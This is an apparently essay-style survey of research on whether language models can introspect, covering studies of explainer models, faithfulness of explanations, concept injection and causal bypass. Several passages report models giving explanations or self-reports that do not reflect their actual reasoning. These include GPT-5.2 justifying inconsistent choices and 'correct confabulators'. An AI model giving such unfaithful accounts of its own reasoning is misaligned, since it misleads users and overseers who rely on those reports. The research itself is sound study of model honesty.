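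In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn to describe its own internal features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that responds to a recognisable kind of text, such as the names of cities. The researchers fed features from Llama 3.1 8B into an "explainer" model and trained the explainer to describe the text that would activate each one. They used several explainers, including a copy of Llama 3.1 8B.

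The table's middle column shows how well each explainer's descriptions matched accepted ones, as judged by another language model. The last column shows how well descriptions of whole activation patterns, which the explainers had not trained on, predicted the real activations. Both scales run up to 100.

| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
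| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target model beat a model almost nine times its size, and on whole activations the larger model did worse than copying a description from the training set. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. They found similar patterns when models had to predict the effect of altering an activation or deleting part of the input.

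But Llama 3.1 8B had no clear advantage over its close relatives, and the 70B model improved much more once the researchers taught it to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format. Singh and colleagues therefore attribute the advantage to architecture, because a model already works in its own format and any other model has to learn it. The advantage has practical value for interpretability, but it is weaker evidence about honesty, because the explainer is describing an activation someone gave it, not one shaping its current answer.

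Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied explanations of the ordinary kind, which models give to users without special training. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts the first one's verdict on a patient who differs in one or two respects, once with the explanation and once without it. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

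$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% scores 30%. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, scores ranged from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same verdict. The models' own explanations were more useful than the replacements in all five families tested, by 1.7 points (Gemma 3) to 4.3 points (GPT-5). The Gemma models showed this advantage even though they don't write out hidden reasoning that they could consult when explaining themselves.

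The effect is impressively consistent but small. If predictors start at 70% accuracy, a 3-point advantage on this scale is worth 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. The outsiders also had less information than in the experiment by Binder and colleagues, since they had not studied a record of the other model's behaviour. With such a record, they might have explained its decisions better.

Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed.

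### Outsiders that match the insider

A harder test compares the model with something very similar to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) did this with 21 open models. A language model assigns a probability to every string of words, and these probabilities reveal much of what it has learned about grammar. For example, it may give "The keys are here" a much higher probability than "The keys is here". The researchers also asked the models direct questions, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities.

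A model's replies could match its probabilities because the sentence is obviously wrong to any competent model. The researchers therefore tested whether a model's replies predicted its own probabilities better than those of another model with nearly identical knowledge. They found no sign of this, either for grammar or for word prediction. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* concludes from this finding that similarity between models largely explained the apparent self-knowledge.

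This result is evidence against privileged access, but it is weaker evidence about honesty. Suppose identical twins went to the same school and are unsure about the same answers. Each can predict the other's doubts as well as her own, yet when one says "I'm not sure", she may be expressing her own doubt. Similarly, a near-copy of a model shares most of its states, so it could predict the model as well as the model predicts itself, whether or not the model's reports depend on those states.

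The twins can't explain a later negative result. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for odd behaviour in realistic conversations and then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that produces random numbers from 2 to 11, giving the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. After the two parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

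Each such experiment yields a yes-or-no question about whether the edit would have changed what the model did. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer these questions about themselves, and also trained each on the same kind of data about the other. The models did as well when answering about each other as when answering about themselves, even though they come from different companies and are not near-copies.

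Training made models much better at the task, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of conversation. But Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript, did about as well as the trained models, so they may have learned how language models behave in general and applied that to themselves. The comparison with outside observers covers only two small models, so a larger model could still have an advantage in reporting on itself.

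### Clues in the input

An outside predictor can be much simpler than another language model. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which a model sees sentences labelled according to its own activations and has to label new ones. Simple classifiers matched or beat the model at this task, though they saw only its initial encoding of each word, before any layer had processed the sentence. Success may therefore not require reading the activations used to label the sentences.

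In another version, the labels came from a probe for moral wrongdoing, so a model could succeed just by noticing that "I told my baby I hated her" describes something bad. The researchers shuffled the moral labels and trained a new probe on them. The new probe still found a direction in the activations, but that direction no longer corresponded to anything obvious in the text. The models' accuracy fell nearly to that of always guessing the more common label.

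One experiment on belief took a model that could correctly name Paris as the capital of France and gave it a text saying the capital was Rome. The model then had to predict which of three classes described how strongly its activations favoured its original answer. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers given only the words "France" and "Rome" were right 50% and 57% of the time, respectively. This shows that the names alone carry enough information to match the models' accuracy, but not that the classifiers learn better, since they were trained on half of a set of 900 examples and the models saw only 30. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers rely on how common the names are.

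The same problem affects claims that models can control their activations. In the earlier work, a model had to write a sentence that raised a probe's reading, which it could do by writing something kind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) made the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score based on a probe of its activations, such as one measuring how positive they were. In some sessions the score rewarded positive readings, in others negative ones, and in others it was random.

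For sentiment at the middle layer, the readings drifted upwards under all three kinds of feedback, so the feedback didn't cause the drift. Across four models and three datasets, Aoki and colleagues found some statistically significant effects, but these were small and inconsistent. The experiment tests control, which is a separate ability from accurate reporting, just as people can usually tell that they are hungry but can't stop being hungry at will.

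### Injected thoughts

Lindsey's concept-injection experiment rules out clues in the input. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on prompts about a concept such as bread and subtracted its activations on neutral prompts. He then added the difference to the model's activations while it read a prompt unrelated to the concept. This prompt explained that a "thought" may have been injected and asked whether the model detected one. The text was the same with or without an injection, yet Claude models sometimes answered correctly and named the concept.

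*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated this with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model raised a false alarm in the 30 and 50 trials without an injection. Among coherent responses, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections and Llama up to 31.7%, depending on the layer. They named the correct concept much less often, at most 13.9% and 12.9% of the time. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" three-quarters of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

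Injection can also make a model more willing to say yes to strange questions. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still said yes more often about its own injected thoughts at that layer. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

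Singh and colleagues added a "gaslighting" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it, but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's original test, often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". A general sensitivity to irregularity would explain both results.

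That is a good objection to the claim that models can tell when someone has tampered with their activations, but it is less damaging to the claim that they can detect their own states. A model told to obsess about bread may well have an unusual amount of bread-related activity, even if it is wrong about where that activity came from. Similarly, someone can be wrong that coffee caused their anxiety and still be right that they are anxious. When users want to know how sure a chatbot is, the cause of its doubt usually matters less.

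The failure to identify content matters more. If a model could tell only that something about its answer was off, it couldn't say whether the user should check the winner's name or the year. The models may also fail to report what they do detect. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which the models denied an injection that had occurred, and measured the odds of "yes" over "no" at intermediate layers. In the middle layers, these odds were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, but the later layers lowered them again.

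### Does honesty about uncertainty need self-monitoring?

Singh and colleagues hold that a model must have privileged access and perform second-order computation to introspect in the strong sense. Privileged access means that the model's report depends on its internal states in a way that the input alone can't reproduce. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a state that is about another state, such as one representing "my answer was a guess". Self-simulation gives privileged access without second-order computation, because the model computes an answer and then reports a property of that answer.

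A model's stated confidence could be a readout of the probabilities that produced its answer, which *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes as a first-order account. On a second-order account, the model evaluates its answer in a separate computation that uses partly independent signals.

The permissive view of honesty requires only the first-order kind, since a readout of the model's probabilities changes when those probabilities change. The model doesn't have to represent them as facts about itself. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) similarly counts any internal signal that separates right answers from wrong ones as self-monitoring, without requiring a separate system to read it.

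The demanding view is harder to classify. Marcus and Schwenkler don't require speakers to scan their own minds, and Singh and colleagues accept that looking to the world, as Evans described, is an easier standard than their own. But Marcus and Schwenkler do require a speaker to grasp that she believes what she says. That grasp is a state about another state, even if she didn't acquire it by inspection, so a bare readout of probabilities would probably not meet their requirement.

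Second-order computation is useful for catching mistakes. If a model always picks the more probable of two options and reports that option's probability, its stated confidence can never be below 50%, so it can never report that its answer is probably wrong. A separate evaluation could bring in new evidence and reach that conclusion. A model without one can still be honest about its uncertainty, but it can't report the doubts that such an evaluation would have raised.

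Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of computation a model uses. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether the supposed self-monitoring signal responds to the right range of cases, whether it can vary independently of the cue that triggers it, and whether the model also uses it for other purposes, such as hedging. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers indirect evidence of this sort from injection experiments. It argues that, before answering, the models process information about the altered state and regulate whether to express it.

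### Changing the state and checking the report

For honesty, it matters more whether the report follows the state at all. Tang, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), using very simple states such as the activation of a single artificial neuron. They trained small models to report the neuron's value after reading a text, and the reports correlated well with the true values on new text.

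Tang and colleagues then replaced the neuron's value with a random one and asked again. For many neurons, especially in later layers and near the start of the text, the reports no longer tracked the value better than chance. The models had learned to estimate the value from something else. For example, if a neuron is usually active when a text mentions a city, a model can learn to report a high value whenever it reads about a city. They call this causal bypass. A chatbot has the same fault if it hedges about every obscure prize, even when it is sure of the winner.

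Altering the state isn't enough by itself, since a model might respond only to unnatural disturbances. The report has to pass two tests:

| Tracks natural values | Tracks altered values | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Causal bypass |
| No | Yes | Detection of anomalies |
| Yes | Yes | The report draws on the state |

Concept injection covers only the altered values, so success there wouldn't show that a model can report its ordinary states.

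Tang and colleagues largely fixed the bypass. During training, they sometimes replaced the neuron's value and rewarded the model for reporting the replacement. The reports then followed both natural and altered values, and they stayed more accurate on unfamiliar text such as Bengali. The skill didn't extend to neurons left out of training. A developer who trained a model this way to report its confidence would therefore have to check whether it could also report its other states.

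It is harder to know what to alter when the states are more complicated. In 2025, Plunkett and colleagues ran an experiment using preferences they had created, which Singh and colleagues consider the most carefully controlled positive result. They trained GPT-4o to choose flats, refrigerators and other things for 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five attributes, and the training data never stated these weights. When the model was asked for the weights, its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with those actually driving its choices. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74 in new domains. An ordinary copy of the model couldn't guess the weights (a correlation of 0.10).

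The model may nevertheless have learned a fact about each person, such as "she dislikes noise", and repeated it without drawing on the process that made the choices. To look for the difference, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* trained Qwen3-32B on similar choices and saved it at two stages. At the early stage, its choices closely followed the intended weights (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). By the later stage, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, even though its training never included reporting.

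They then added small sets of extra weights to both versions, training each set on one new imaginary person, and scored how much each part of a set contributed to the choices and to the reports. The similarity between the two lists of scores would be 1 if the same parts mattered in the same proportions. It averaged 0.34 for 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 for 32 with inaccurate ones. The reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. The choices also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

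As a further check, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured their effect on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the full effect. This is good evidence that their reports and choices had a common cause.

The method doesn't require anyone to understand the report, which would be useful where nobody can check what a model says about itself. But the scores for the two groups overlap, so the method can't yet be used to judge a single model. All the accurate models also came from the later version of Qwen and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier version, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between those versions. The researchers suggest that an accurate model with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports through a process unconnected to its choices.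 On the permissive view, such a model would be accurate about itself without being honest.

### Why the results differ

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that such access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies gave models different tasks.

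Models report most accurately on properties they can compute in a single step, such as a feature of a short answer. They are bad at reporting what a long response will contain or what caused it. Confidence in a short factual answer should be among the easier properties to report, because the model has to compare the possible answers anyway. But word prediction should be easy for the same reason, and Song, Hu and Mahowald found no self-knowledge there, so a model can evidently compute a quantity without being able to report it.

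Training helps to close that gap. Song, Hu and Mahowald tested models without further training, whereas Binder and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Plunkett and colleagues all trained theirs to perform the task or to report on it. But training isn't always necessary or sufficient. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage in untrained models, while Karvonen and colleagues trained their models and found no advantage. Training can also teach a model to produce the right reports for the wrong reasons, as the neuron experiments show.

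The size of the insider's advantage also depends on the outsider. Llama 3.1 8B appears to have privileged self-knowledge when compared with Qwen3-8B, but not when compared with Llama 3 8B. An outsider with no record of the model's behaviour is easier to beat than one that has studied thousands of examples. Because the advantage can change while the model stays the same, a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot's "60%" expresses its own confidence would learn more by changing that confidence and asking again.
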